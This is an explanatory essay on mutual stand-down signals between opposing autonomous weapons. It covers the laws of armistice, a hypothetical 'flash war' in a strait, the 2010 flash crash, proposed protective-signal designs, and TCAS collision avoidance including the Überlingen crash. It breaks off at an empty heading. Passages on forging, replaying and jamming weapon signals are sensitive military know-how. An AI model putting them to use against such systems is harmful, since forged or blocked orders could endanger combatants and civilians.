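# Mutual stand-down signals and automated ceasefires between opposing autonomous forces

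## What is a mutual stand-down signal, and why would opposing machines need one?

A stand-down signal is a machine-readable message that orders autonomous weapons to stop attacking. It is mutual when both sides in a conflict have built their weapons to obey it, so that one message stops both forces together. No fielded example is known, but there are a few proposals, and working systems in aviation, shipping, cryptography and ceasefire monitoring each address part of the problem.

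*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once a person has activated it. A sensor reading, such as heat, movement or the radar signature of a type of vehicle, triggers the strike. Mines fit this definition, and so do some loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until they find a target) and the automatic guns that shoot down missiles close to a warship.

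### How it differs from older ways of stopping

An own-side recall is a stop command that a force sends to its own weapons and that the enemy cannot send. The ICRC wants a treaty to require something close to this, with human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation". But a recall does not stop the other side's weapons, so a commander who recalls every drone while the enemy's keep coming leaves only the enemy's drones in the air.

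The other methods are much older. Their rules are in the Regulations attached to the 1907 Hague Convention (*Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land*, National Security Archive copy). According to an introduction to the Convention on the legal website lagen.nu, these rules are customary law and so bind even states that never joined.

A mutual stand-down differs from both a flag of truce and a surrender. A flag of truce is used to start talks. Under Article 32 of the Hague Regulations, the enemy may not attack an envoy who comes forward with a white flag, or the trumpeter, bugler or drummer with him. Article 33 lets the enemy commander refuse to receive the envoy, and neither article requires the armies around him to hold their fire. In a surrender, only one side lays down its arms. Its members are taken captive, and Article 23 forbids the victor to kill them. In a mutual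 stand-down, both forces stop fighting but keep their weapons, so either could start again.

A mutual stand-down signal most closely resembles a negotiated ceasefire, which the Regulations call an armistice. Article 36 describes an armistice as a suspension of military operations by mutual agreement. If the parties set no end date, either may resume fighting after warning the enemy as the terms require. Article 37 allows an armistice to cover the whole war or only certain units within a fixed radius.

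Article 38 of the 1907 Hague Regulations requires official notice of an armistice, in good time, to the authorities and the troops. Hostilities stop immediately after that notice or on a date the parties have fixed. Agreeing to stop and telling the forces to stop are therefore separate acts, with a gap between them. Officers notify soldiers by passing on an order. For an autonomous weapon, somebody has to turn the armistice into a message that the weapon can receive, check and act on. That message is the stand-down signal, and it serves as the notice that Article 38 requires. The agreement under Article 36 still has to come first, perhaps years earlier, when the two states settle which message will make their weapons stop.

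The old rules handle one case badly, which is a drone that misses the message and goes on shooting. When private persons break an armistice on their own initiative, Article 41 lets the injured side demand only their punishment and, if necessary, compensation. Article 40 covers serious violations by a party to the armistice, and it lets the other party denounce the agreement and, in urgent cases, resume fighting immediately. A military drone isn't a private person acting alone, so Article 40 seems to fit better, and a missed message could therefore restart the war.

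### An accident over a strait

In a hypothetical case, two states, North and South, face each other across a strait 100 kilometres wide. Each has 1,000 armed drones that cruise at 200 kilometres an hour, some on patrol over the water and the rest on launchers ashore. Neither government wants a war. Then a southern drone drifts close to a northern one. The northern drone's software classifies the approach as an attempt to seize the drone, and the drone fires.

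The trigger is plausible. China once took a US underwater drone from the South China Sea and returned it after a protest. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons. In *Army of None*, a talk on his book of the same name, Scharre (2018) imagined a similar incident in which one robot seizes another that has orders to shoot. Automated weapons have already made fatal mistakes in identifying targets. In an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre said that Patriot air-defence batteries fired on their own side in 2003.

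This could lead to a flash war, a rapid escalation in which opposing automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. Each state tunes its drones' rules in secret, because an enemy who knew the rules could exploit them. Neither state has therefore tested its software against the other's, and nobody on either shore knows how the two will behave together. Competition could also make it harder for people to intervene. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank where Scharre works, describes how militaries could be driven to take people out of the decision even when they would rather not, because a slower force falls behind.

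When the first shot comes, the southern drones return fire under their own rules. The northern software classes this as a new attack and fires back. Nothing has malfunctioned, and each side's drones are following their rules correctly. CNAS likewise says that autonomous systems in contested areas will follow their programming even where it no longer matches what the commander wanted. By the time an officer on either shore has worked out who fired first, a few hundred aircraft may be fighting.

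Stopping is then harder than starting, because the officer who sees the mistake can recall only his own drones, and would have to do so under fire, guessing that the opposing officer will do the same. *Preventing a flash war*, by Brown, Gould and Hamilton for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, compares escalation to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A signal that halted both forces at once would spare the two officers that choice.

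### The flash crash of 2010

The phrase "flash war" comes from a comparison with the stock market. On 6 May 2010, share indices that were already down more than 4% fell a further 5 to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official report of the US market regulators.

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the sequence in that report. At 2:32 in the afternoon, a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It sold the contracts in 20 minutes, whereas the company had once needed more than five hours to sell that many.

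The speed came from a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought the first batches and soon sold them on, often to each other. That raised the volume of trading, so the program, which was tied to volume, sold faster. In one 14-second span after 2:45, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price dropped 1.7%.

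At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contracts trade, paused trading in them for five seconds. Their prices steadied when trading resumed, and then recovered. But within 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 individual securities went through at prices 60% or more away from where they had just been, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed after the close to cancel those trades.

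The market as a whole already had circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too far, but none tripped that day. The regulators added one for single shares, which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The market-wide breakers later tripped four times in March 2020, and the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) examines those halts.

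Many trading firms had automatic pauses of their own, which also tripped during the crash. Regulators concluded that a single firm stepping back does little harm, but when many did so together, the buyers disappeared and shares sold for a penny. The exchange's halt, which calmed the futures market, applied to everyone trading there. A mutual signal in the strait would likewise have to bind both sides, whereas an own-side recall resembles a firm's private pause.

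The flash crash is only a partial analogy for a flash war. The essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls high-frequency algorithms the primary drivers of the crash. But *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of the trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause it and had traded the same way on the three previous days. 6 May was unusual for its large, brief shortage of long-term buyers. On that evidence, the crash had more to do with one badly handled sale than with algorithms competing against each other. The essay also says the Dow Jones index fell over 9% in five minutes, a figure that seems to include the day's earlier decline. These problems don't affect the feedback loop between the selling program and the traders' volume, which is the part of the comparison the flash-war argument needs. The remedy transfers less well to war, where losses such as a sunk ship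 can't be reversed the way an exchange cancels a bad trade.

Scharre points to a larger difference: "There is no referee to call time-out in war." An exchange can halt every trader because it runs the market, but no one has that authority over both forces in the strait. Seven years after that talk, in the interview with 80,000 Hours, he still saw no good way to do in war what circuit breakers do in markets. Without a referee, two governments that distrust each other would have to build the means of stopping into their weapons beforehand.

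### Would people have time to step in?

Scharre himself gave the best reply to the flash-war argument when he took questions after the 2018 talk. He said that flash wars at the physical level were "probably not that plausible", because machines that have to move through air or water are slow enough that people could at least begin to react. He worried more about cyberspace, where programs can act on each other within milliseconds.

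The strait example partly supports his view. A drone takes half an hour to cross the strait, long enough for a telephone call between capitals. But two patrols closing head-on from two kilometres apart meet in 18 seconds. So people might well stop a coast-to-coast war, but the skirmish that started it would be over before they could act.

Human approval also slows things down. When Scharre spoke to 80,000 Hours, most of the drones at the front in Ukraine were remotely controlled, and he thought war too fast for humans to control might be several decades away. The ICRC reports that almost all of today's autonomous weapons are supervised in real time by operators who can intervene. For forces like these, a hotline and each side's ability to recall its own weapons might be enough.

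That may change. The ICRC also sees states loosening the limits on where they use such weapons and against which targets. Human supervision can be weak too. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay predicts that commanders with only minutes to decide will rely on the machine's judgement, and an operator cannot supervise a weapon at all once the enemy has cut the radio link. The case for a mutual signal therefore rests more on the forces that states are starting to build than on the ones they have now.

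### What the signal would have to do

Once shooting has started over the strait, a stand-down signal would have to meet five conditions. It must be genuine, it must reach the weapons, the weapons must obey it, each side must be able to check that the other has stopped, and both states must have been willing to install it.

The first requirement is that the signal be genuine, because a side could gain so much by forging it. If South could send a forged signal to northern drones alone, it could make its enemy's drones stand down while its own kept fighting. Sending a false signal that the receiver takes as genuine is called spoofing. Ships and aircraft already encounter forged signals from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS, such as GPS and Galileo) and false entries on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio broadcast ships use to report their identity, position and course.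 Drones can be vulnerable to similar attacks. Scharre describes a hacker who built a drone that sought out other drones and took control of them over their radio links. This works on commercial models with unencrypted links, but military links are harder to break into.

The usual defence is a digital signature, a code attached to a message. The sender makes it with a private key, a number that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code but cannot use that key to make one. If a forger changes a single character of the message, the check fails. North and South might go further and require a joint signature, which is valid only if both took part in making it. Even a perfect signature does not prevent replay, in which an enemy records a genuine message and sends it again later. Last year's stand-down order would still carry a valid signature, so the weapon also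 needs a way to tell whether a message is new.

None of this helps if jamming blocks the message. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot read it. The United States has acknowledged Russian jamming of its drones' links in Syria, Scharre notes, and links that resist jamming cost more and have a shorter range. In the strait, both sides would probably already be jamming to cut the enemy's drones off from their operators, and the same noise could block the order to stop. Militaries have to decide anyway what a drone does when it loses its link. One answer is expiring authority, a permission to attack that lapses after a set time unless the commander renews it, so that a drone cut off from its commander eventually stops attacking.

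Whether a weapon can follow a stand-down order depends on its design. A fire-and-forget missile cannot be given new orders after launch. Israel's Harpy, a drone that hunts for radars, can loiter for up to two and a half hours, which would at least leave time for a message to arrive. The two states would also have to agree whether a drone told to stop in mid-strait should fly home, land on the water or circle, and whether it may still defend itself. Civil aviation has a tested version of a machine-issued order that two crews who don't know each other must both follow, called a resolution advisory. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system issues the advisory to its pilots, instructing them to climb, descend or hold vertical speed.

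Each commander will then want verification, which means checking by observation or inspection whether the other side has done what it agreed to do. Because of Article 40, a wrong conclusion could restart the fighting. Even if the northern commander sees that the southern drones have stopped, he may still wonder whether the South knows that his have. Common knowledge, in which each side knows a fact, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end, is hard to reach over radio links that lose messages.

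The last test is political, since each state would be giving its enemy some control over when its own weapons stop fighting. A southern government that wanted a northern island, for example, could land its troops first and call for the stand-down an hour later. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay, which favours a battlefield circuit breaker, concedes that one might help an aggressor who achieves his aims without triggering it. No treaty obliges any state to take that risk, and the next decision on rules for autonomous weapons is due in Geneva in November 2026.

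## What has been proposed so far?

Five published designs each address part of the problem, but none specifies a general stand-down message that would make both sides' weapons stop attacking altogether. Most let a hospital, an aid convoy or a surrendering soldier signal a weapon not to attack. Two address ceasefires more directly, by giving a weapon a timetable or keeping a shared record of violations.

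### Asking the enemy to stop

Before North could ask South's machines for a ceasefire, the two sides would need a shared message format. Armies usually design their signals in secret and for their own use. The Whiteflag protocol, a free and open standard for digital messages in wars and disasters, is an attempt to supply a common format. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2023) describe the protocol in *Developing a trusted human-AI network for humanitarian benefit* and propose a larger network built on it.

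Whiteflag users post their messages on a blockchain, a shared database that many computers copy. Anyone can add an entry, but changing an old one is very hard because every later entry would have to change too. An army, an aid organisation or a single person could post, and the software could run on phones, beacons, command systems or autonomous machines. The receiver can check who sent a message, and the sender cannot deny having sent it. Senders can encrypt a message so that only parties they trust can read it. Encryption is more useful for an aid convoy that fears attack than for a stand-down order, which every weapon on both sides would need to read.

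The protocol has nine kinds of message. A sender can mark something that international law protects, call for help, warn of a danger such as a minefield, report the status of a person or object, mark infrastructure such as a water plant, announce the movements of a convoy, make a request, link to further information, or add free text. Examples of protective signs include "White Flag", hospitals and safety zones, and examples of requests include "Cease fire" and access to an area.

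One side could therefore use Whiteflag to send a ceasefire request in a standard form. But none of the nine kinds is an order, and a request, like a flag of truce, stops nothing until the other side accepts it and orders its own weapons to stop.

The blockchain is also better suited to keeping records than to delivering urgent messages. When communications fail, each copy records what was known at that place and time, and the copies synchronise once contact returns. Devitt and colleagues value this because an investigator can later see what a commander knew when he attacked. But a drone cut off over the strait would receive the request only when its link came back.

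Whiteflag has been tested more than the other four designs. The consulting firm Capgemini produced a simulation test report in 2018, and Devitt and colleagues put the protocol at level 5 on a nine-level scale of technological readiness, which means it works technically and seems useful but still needs operational trials and integration into real systems. Timo Schless co-wrote both their paper and the protocol's specification, so the rating isn't independent. The paper describes no test in which a weapon received a Whiteflag message and held its fire.

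The larger network is called PAUSE, for Protected Assurance Understanding Situation & Entities. It would combine Whiteflag messages with reports from witnesses, drones and satellites. To deal with lies in these reports, Devitt and colleagues suggest a method called TIDY, which gives less weight to sources whose earlier reports proved unreliable. TIDY also groups similar sources, for instance by nationality or affiliation, and draws on different groups, so that a large bloc of colluding sources cannot decide the result by numbers alone. Each army or aid organisation would set its own threshold for acting on the information, and none would have to obey a PAUSE message.

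PAUSE is still a concept, and its designers present their paper as a first step before trials. Their real-world example is the Human Security Information System, which the US aid agency USAID was developing in 2023. It would feed the locations of clinics and other civilian sites into military systems, again to inform the people who decide on strikes.

Information of this kind doesn't always prevent an attack. In 2015 US forces struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan that had reported its location and was on the military's no-strike list. Devitt and colleagues attribute the strike to human error under time pressure. A better network might have helped, although the military already had the information.

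### Making the weapon break off

One proposal is to let a machine veto attacks. Devitt and colleagues describe MinAI, a "minimally-just" system that judges whether an attack is forbidden, but not whether one is required. The operator and the machine each assess the target, and the attack goes ahead only if both consider it unprotected. The paper sets out the eight combinations of the target's true status, the operator's perception and the machine's perception. In six of them, the operator, the machine or both call off the attack. In one of the other two, both fail to recognize a protected target and the weapon hits it.

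A stand-down signal would work well as a veto, because an enemy who forged one could stop a weapon but not aim it. The drawback is that some lawful attacks would fail. Devitt and colleagues expect honest errors to stop lawful attacks only rarely, and they would rely on new laws against perfidy, the war crime of feigning protected status to betray an enemy's trust, to deal with deliberate deception.

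Their paper includes video images in which image-recognition software picks out red crosses on tents and trucks, a person with a white flag, and two people with their hands up, separate from a rifle. The images show that recognition is possible in some scenes, but the paper gives no error rates with them, so they are little evidence of how often the software would fail in smoke or at night.

The Human Flag initiative promotes HF SIGNAL 01, a protocol to help autonomous systems recognise civilians who are surrendering. Human Flag's *About HF SIGNAL 01* describes visual, thermal and digital cues, with a technical specification that software can read. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* describes plans for a digital version of the red cross that would mark computer systems.

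Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024), in *A next-generation protective emblem*, give the most detailed account of a weapon that breaks off an attack by itself. They work at two military colleges in Hamburg, and the German defence ministry funded the project. Because a missile fired from hundreds of kilometres away may be unable to detect a red cross painted on a roof, they want an emblem that works across several parts of the spectrum, including radar, radio and infrared.

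A field hospital would constantly broadcast a radar signal carrying its position and a secure code. A missile that picked up the signal would work out its own position by GPS, then query a database to check that a protected site is on record at the hospital's position and that the code is authentic. Next it would send a radio query to the hospital, where an RFID tag, a small chip that answers such queries with stored data, would reply. After receiving the reply, the missile would have to stop its attack and steer out of the protected zone. Hinck and colleagues estimate that the radar signal could reach a missile up to 30 seconds before impact.

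Hinck and colleagues would make emblems harder to forge by giving each one a digital certificate, as websites have. A trusted body would sign the certificate and could revoke it later, and it could revoke every emblem held by a faction that cheats. The researchers considered a blockchain but decided against it, because enemies find it hard to agree on who deserves an emblem, and writing their rules for agreement into software makes the task more complex and prone to error. They prefer a neutral central authority and name the ICRC. A standard certificate takes up one to two kilobytes and a simple RFID tag holds about one, so the certificate might have to shrink.

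The database query is a weak point because a jammed missile can't make it. Hinck and colleagues suggest referring unclear cases to a human operator, but a missile that can't reach the database may not be able to reach an operator either. Jamming the hospital's beacon would remove its protection altogether.

Ambulances and wounded soldiers have no fixed position to register. One suggestion is to put an RFID tag in every portable weapon in the world and treat anyone without a tag as protected. This would require every manufacturer to take part and every existing rifle to be tagged, and a soldier could still gain protection by removing the tag from his weapon.

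The alternative for people on the move is a machine-learning model that would use a drone's cameras and infrared sensors to tell combatants from the wounded and the surrendering by their posture, body temperature and surroundings. Hinck and colleagues suggest training it on footage from recent wars, video games and films, and on deliberately misleading images so that it learns to resist tricks. The model would also have to run on a drone's limited computing hardware. They report no tests of the model, the beacon or the full sequence of checks, and rely instead on results from other fields, such as software that reads traffic signs.

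They acknowledge the temptation to cheat, writing that halting an enemy's weapons automatically "would confer a huge advantage to the attacked entity". Asking a human to confirm each emblem wouldn't remove the advantage, because the attack would pause during the check and the defender could use the time to shoot the weapon down. A mutual stand-down signal would weaken this temptation somewhat, since a false signal would also halt the cheat's own weapons, unless he could keep the signal from his own side.

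### Stopping at an agreed hour

A weapon can also stop because its own side has told it when a ceasefire begins. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (Musandu, 2014) includes such a rule in its design for a safety switch on autonomous weapons. Musandu, an independent researcher, was responding to the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", software that blocks unlawful attacks after the weapon has selected them. He considered the governor a bottleneck that could not learn. In his design, the weapon can fire only after a check of the target has switched it on.

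Each time the weapon senses a target, its software creates a "codified key", a record that includes the identities of the weapon and the target, the time, the sensor readings, and whether the target seems hostile, friendly or neutral. It makes a new key even for a target it has seen before, so new information can change the outcome. The key then triggers one of 14 rules. Under one rule, the weapon tracks a surrendered target without shooting. Another calls off a missile in flight if what looked like a man planting a roadside bomb turns out to be a toddler playing marbles.

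Rule 11 covers the end of hostilities. The weapon works with a command centre to compare its time-stamps with a ceasefire timetable, and stops once the ceasefire has come into effect. If North and South loaded the same timetable, both forces would stop at the agreed hour without signalling each other. But the two governments would have to agree on the hour beforehand, so the rule could not stop a fight that began by accident 20 seconds ago. Each side would also control its own timetable, so under Rule 11 each side would be recalling its own weapons at a time set in advance.

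Musandu's rules could also conflict during a ceasefire. Under Rule 4, a weapon attacks anyone who attacks it, so a drone that came under fire after the agreed hour would trigger both Rule 4 and Rule 11. His design treats this as a "key clash". The command module cancels any action that has not yet happened and waits for the next key, which might well clash again. The drone could therefore hold its fire while the enemy shot at it, even though nobody had decided that it should.

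Musandu anticipates "induced attacks", in which tampering or deception makes the weapon fire, but he describes no way to authenticate the timetable or the command centre's messages. He deliberately left source code out of the paper and reports no test.

A timetable also does nothing about a side that breaks the ceasefire later. In *The Use of Blockchain to Facilitate Ceasefire Agreements Enhanced with Military-Grade Communications*, a 2025 conference paper, Igboanusi and Kim look for a way to expose and penalize violations of a ceasefire that people have already negotiated.

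One proposed tool is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out agreed steps when set conditions are met. The parties record a digital fingerprint of the ceasefire terms, with start and end dates, and pay money into a common pool. A mediator authorises monitors, which may be people, drones or ground sensors. Either party can report a violation, and if the mediator confirms it, the program adds a point to the offender's score. When the ceasefire period ends, the party with fewer confirmed violations receives a larger share of the pool. The parties send large or secret evidence over encrypted military links and store only its fingerprint on the blockchain, so that anyone can detect a later change.

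Igboanusi and Kim's contract has 14 functions, none of which sends a signal to a weapon. The mediator can mark a ceasefire as concluded or terminated, and a drone could in principle read that entry, but they don't propose this. The scheme also depends on a mediator both sides trust. A state that expected to win territory by cheating might be willing to lose its share of the pool.

Igboanusi and Kim put a smart contract on a blockchain, where it logged the start of an agreement, which confirms that the code runs. They also mention tests in simulated conflicts and conclude that their results show "significant potential" to improve transparency and trust, but they give no figures from the simulations.

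### One target or all of them

The table compares the five designs.

| Design | Who sends | Who must obey | How the receiver checks it | Built or tested | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiteflag, as Devitt and colleagues describe it | Any army, aid organisation or person | Nobody | Verifiable sender and a permanent blockchain record | Working software and a 2018 simulation test | Nothing until the other side agrees |
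| PAUSE, by Devitt and colleagues | Whiteflag users, witnesses and sensors | Nobody, as each receiver decides | Whiteflag's checks, plus a weighing of sources | Concept only | Attacks on protected people and places |
| Safety switch, by Musandu | The weapon's own command centre | Weapons of the side that installs it | No method given | No code or test | One side's attacks, from an agreed hour |
| Cross-frequency emblem, by Hinck and colleagues | The protected site | Every weapon, under a new treaty | Certificate, database and RFID reply | No test reported | The attack on that site |
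| Blockchain ceasefire, by Igboanusi and Kim | The parties, monitors and a mediator | No weapon | Blockchain record and the mediator's ruling | Prototype contract, with no simulation figures | Nothing directly, though violations cost money |

The emblem is the only design in which a weapon must obey a signal from outside its own force. It requires the weapon to spare a single site, whereas a stand-down signal requires it to spare everything. Widening the emblem to do this, by replacing the code for a hospital with one for "all targets", makes several things harder.

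The law already forbids attacks on hospitals, so an emblem helps an army do what it must do anyway. No comparable rule obliges a state to accept a ceasefire. The owner of a weapon built to obey a stand-down signal would be giving up otherwise lawful attacks and would want some control over when that happens.

A neutral body can also vouch for a hospital far more easily than for a ceasefire. The ICRC can visit a building and see what is inside. To vouch for a ceasefire, it would have to know that both governments had agreed to one. For the signal to stop a flash war, it would have to learn this within seconds.

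Mistakes can also do more harm with a stand-down order than with a protective emblem. A forged stand-down order could halt all 1,000 northern drones at once, whereas a forged hospital emblem protects one building that the enemy could otherwise have hit. A stand-down also has to hold everywhere, not just near a marked site, until another message ends it, and that message needs the same protection against forgery.

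Parts of these designs could still be combined. Whiteflag could carry the ceasefire request, and a weapon could use a certificate check like the one for the emblem to confirm that both governments had accepted it. A veto like MinAI's could then stop the weapon from firing, and a shared record could later show who had complied. None of the proposals combines them this way, and none reports a test of the most important step, in which a weapon receives an outside signal and breaks off its attack.

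Research on this stage of a war seems thin in general. A white paper from the End of War Project identifies a significant gap in scholarship and policy on the use of technology at the end of war, though it is about humanitarian uses, such as protecting refugees from traffickers. Governments have funded some of the work on these designs. Germany's defence ministry funded work on the emblem, and the Australian government funded the paper on PAUSE through a defence research centre. Published papers cannot settle whether any government has designed a mutual signal, since a government that had done so might well keep it secret.

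## How do aircraft collision-avoidance systems agree on who climbs and who descends?

When two airliners are about to collide, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) on each one issues a resolution advisory to its own pilots. The two systems coordinate within seconds so that one crew climbs while the other descends, even if the aircraft belong to rival airlines from different countries. The United States has required TCAS II since 1994 on civilian turbine-engined aircraft carrying more than 30 passengers, according to 2024 slides from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

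Collisions prompted the development of these systems, which an FAA booklet on TCAS II traces back to 1956, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. Engineers first tried systems that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft. These proved impractical, largely because two aircraft must not dodge the same way, and they need a reliable radio link to prevent that. Later designs had the link and worked in staged encounters, but they protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment, and they would have set off too many needless alarms near busy airports.

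The design that succeeded used transponders, the radio sets that reply to air traffic control radars. By the mid-1970s every airliner and military aircraft had one, as did many private planes. The first airline to install the new system therefore gained protection against most other aircraft without waiting for anyone else to buy it. After another collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress made the system compulsory. A stand-down signal lacks this advantage because no weapon in service is known to carry a receiver for one.

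### One encounter, step by step

TCAS sends a radio interrogation about once a second, and the transponders on nearby aircraft reply. A reply gives the other aircraft's distance and rough direction, and usually its altitude. Each Mode S transponder, the newer type, has its own address, so TCAS can query one aircraft at a time and exchange data with it. TCAS uses several replies in a row to work out how fast the two aircraft are closing.

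It then estimates the time left until their closest approach, which engineers call tau:

tau in seconds = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots

A similar calculation gives the time until both aircraft are at the same altitude. TCAS relies mainly on time because aircraft closing quickly need an alarm at a greater distance than aircraft closing slowly. When two aircraft converge so slowly that the calculated time stays long even when they are close, TCAS uses fixed distances instead.

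The thresholds depend on altitude. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, pilots get a traffic advisory with 48 seconds remaining, warning them to look out for the other aircraft, and a resolution advisory at 35 seconds. Just above 1,000 feet, those figures fall to 25 and 15 seconds, because earlier warnings would cause frequent alarms around airports.

Suppose aircraft A is flying level at 36,000 feet and aircraft B at 36,200 feet, and they are closing at 720 knots, or one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) every five seconds. At 9.6 nautical miles, 48 seconds remain and both crews hear "traffic, traffic". At 7 nautical miles, 35 seconds remain, and A's system classifies B as a threat because the 200-foot altitude gap is below the 700-foot threshold for that height.

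A's computer now models a climb and a descent. It assumes that the pilot will start to respond within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute (25 feet a second). In the time left, A could change its altitude by about 700 feet. A descent would put it about 900 feet below B, whereas a climb would take it through B's altitude and leave it only about 500 feet above. At this height, TCAS aims for at least 600 feet of vertical separation and avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude where it can, so it selects a descent.

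A's system also sends B's system a coordination message over the Mode S link, restricting B to upward advisories so the two aircraft don't both descend. B's system checks for such a message before selecting its own advisory and, if one has arrived, selects the opposite direction. One aircraft usually detects the threat slightly before the other, so its system's choice determines the direction for both. Both systems then repeat their messages every second for as long as the advisory lasts.

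If both pilots respond as expected, the gap between the aircraft exceeds 600 feet about 15 seconds after the advisory, with some 20 seconds to spare. Both systems then switch to "level off, level off" so the aircraft don't stray further than necessary. If both had descended at the same rate, they would still have been 200 feet apart.

Occasionally the two systems detect each other at the same instant, and each chooses a direction before receiving the other's message. If both aircraft are at 36,000 feet, both systems may choose a descent. The system on the aircraft with the higher Mode S address then detects the conflict and reverses its choice. The rule is arbitrary, but the systems don't need to negotiate because both already contain it.

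A stand-down needs no tie-breaker of this kind, because both sides would do the same thing. But a drone that stops shooting alone gets no protection from doing so, whereas an aircraft that follows its TCAS advisory alone does. If B's crew ignores its advisory and stays level, A still gets about 900 feet of separation by descending.

TCAS also went through far more testing than any of the proposals for sparing hospitals or recording ceasefires. Its developers ran millions of computer simulations. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours on scheduled flights, with the displays hidden from the pilots, and in 1987 it flew an improved version for about 1,200 hours with the displays on. Safety studies cited by the FAA estimated that TCAS would prevent more than 90% of near mid-air collisions but cause a few that would not otherwise have happened. The system depends on the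 other aircraft reporting its altitude correctly, and on its pilot not manoeuvring in a way that defeats the advisory. Pilots did manoeuvre that way in two encounters 17 months apart, with serious consequences.

### A near miss over Japan

On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft were on crossing courses near the city of Yaizu. Flight 958, a DC-10, was cruising at 37,000 feet. According to the Aviation Safety Network, a trainee controller had cleared flight 907, a Boeing 747, to climb to 39,000 feet. The climb took it through the DC-10's altitude. The aircraft were about ten miles apart when the controller noticed the conflict.

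The controller told the 747 to descend to 35,000 feet, when the sensible order was for the DC-10 to descend. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission found that controllers had mistaken one aircraft for the other. The controllers also issued a descent order to Japan Airlines flight 957, which did not exist.

TCAS instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend at the same moment that the controller ordered the 747 to descend. *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), in the ACAS II Bulletin published by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, reports that the 747's captain descended because he could see the DC-10's contrail and assumed that the controller had taken the DC-10 into account. As he read the order back over the radio, the word "climb" was audible in the cockpit. The DC-10's crew followed their advisory and also descended.

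Both systems then issued stronger advisories in the same directions as before. The DC-10's crew extended the speed brakes to descend faster, while the 747's crew disregarded the "increase climb" advisory and kept descending. Each crew could see the other aircraft, and at the last moment the DC-10's pilots pulled up and the 747's pilots pushed down. The 747 passed underneath the DC-10.

The bulletin estimates the vertical gap at 130 feet, about twice the height of a 747. Fullbrook (2002), reporting on the investigation for Flight International, gave a miss distance of only 10 metres. The two aircraft carried 677 people, and the violent manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747, nine seriously. If its crew had obeyed the first advisory, the 747 would have been at about 37,800 feet when the paths crossed, well above the DC-10.

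### The Überlingen collision

The same conflict of orders killed 71 people late on 1 July 2002, before investigators had finished their report on the Japanese case. A Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance, on courses that crossed at right angles. They were closing at just over 700 knots.

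One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft, along with a delayed Airbus landing elsewhere on another frequency. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated on quiet nights for years. Technicians were working on the radar system, so the Zurich controller had no visual warning of conflicts, and the direct phone lines to neighbouring centres were down. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his screen two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone.

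BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from the recorders.

| Seconds before collision | Controller | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Orders the Tupolev to descend | | Crew prepares to descend |
| 36 | | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the pilot obeys | TCAS: "climb, climb"; the pilot is already starting down |
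| 29 | Repeats his order | Descending | Crew acknowledges the order and keeps descending |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" | Descending |
| 13 | Misses the Boeing's radio call | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Descending |
| 8 | | Descending | TCAS: "increase climb"; descent continues |

In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS had ordered a climb. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?" A few seconds later the controller repeated his order and added that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

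The BFU investigators concluded that the controller's order, although late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not issued advisories, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed underneath. The TCAS advisories would also have prevented it if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS.

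Neither crew broke a clear rule. The Tupolev operator's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller did not know that TCAS had issued any advisories. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the advisory, but a call from the Airbus drowned out part of the message.

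### Deciding which order wins

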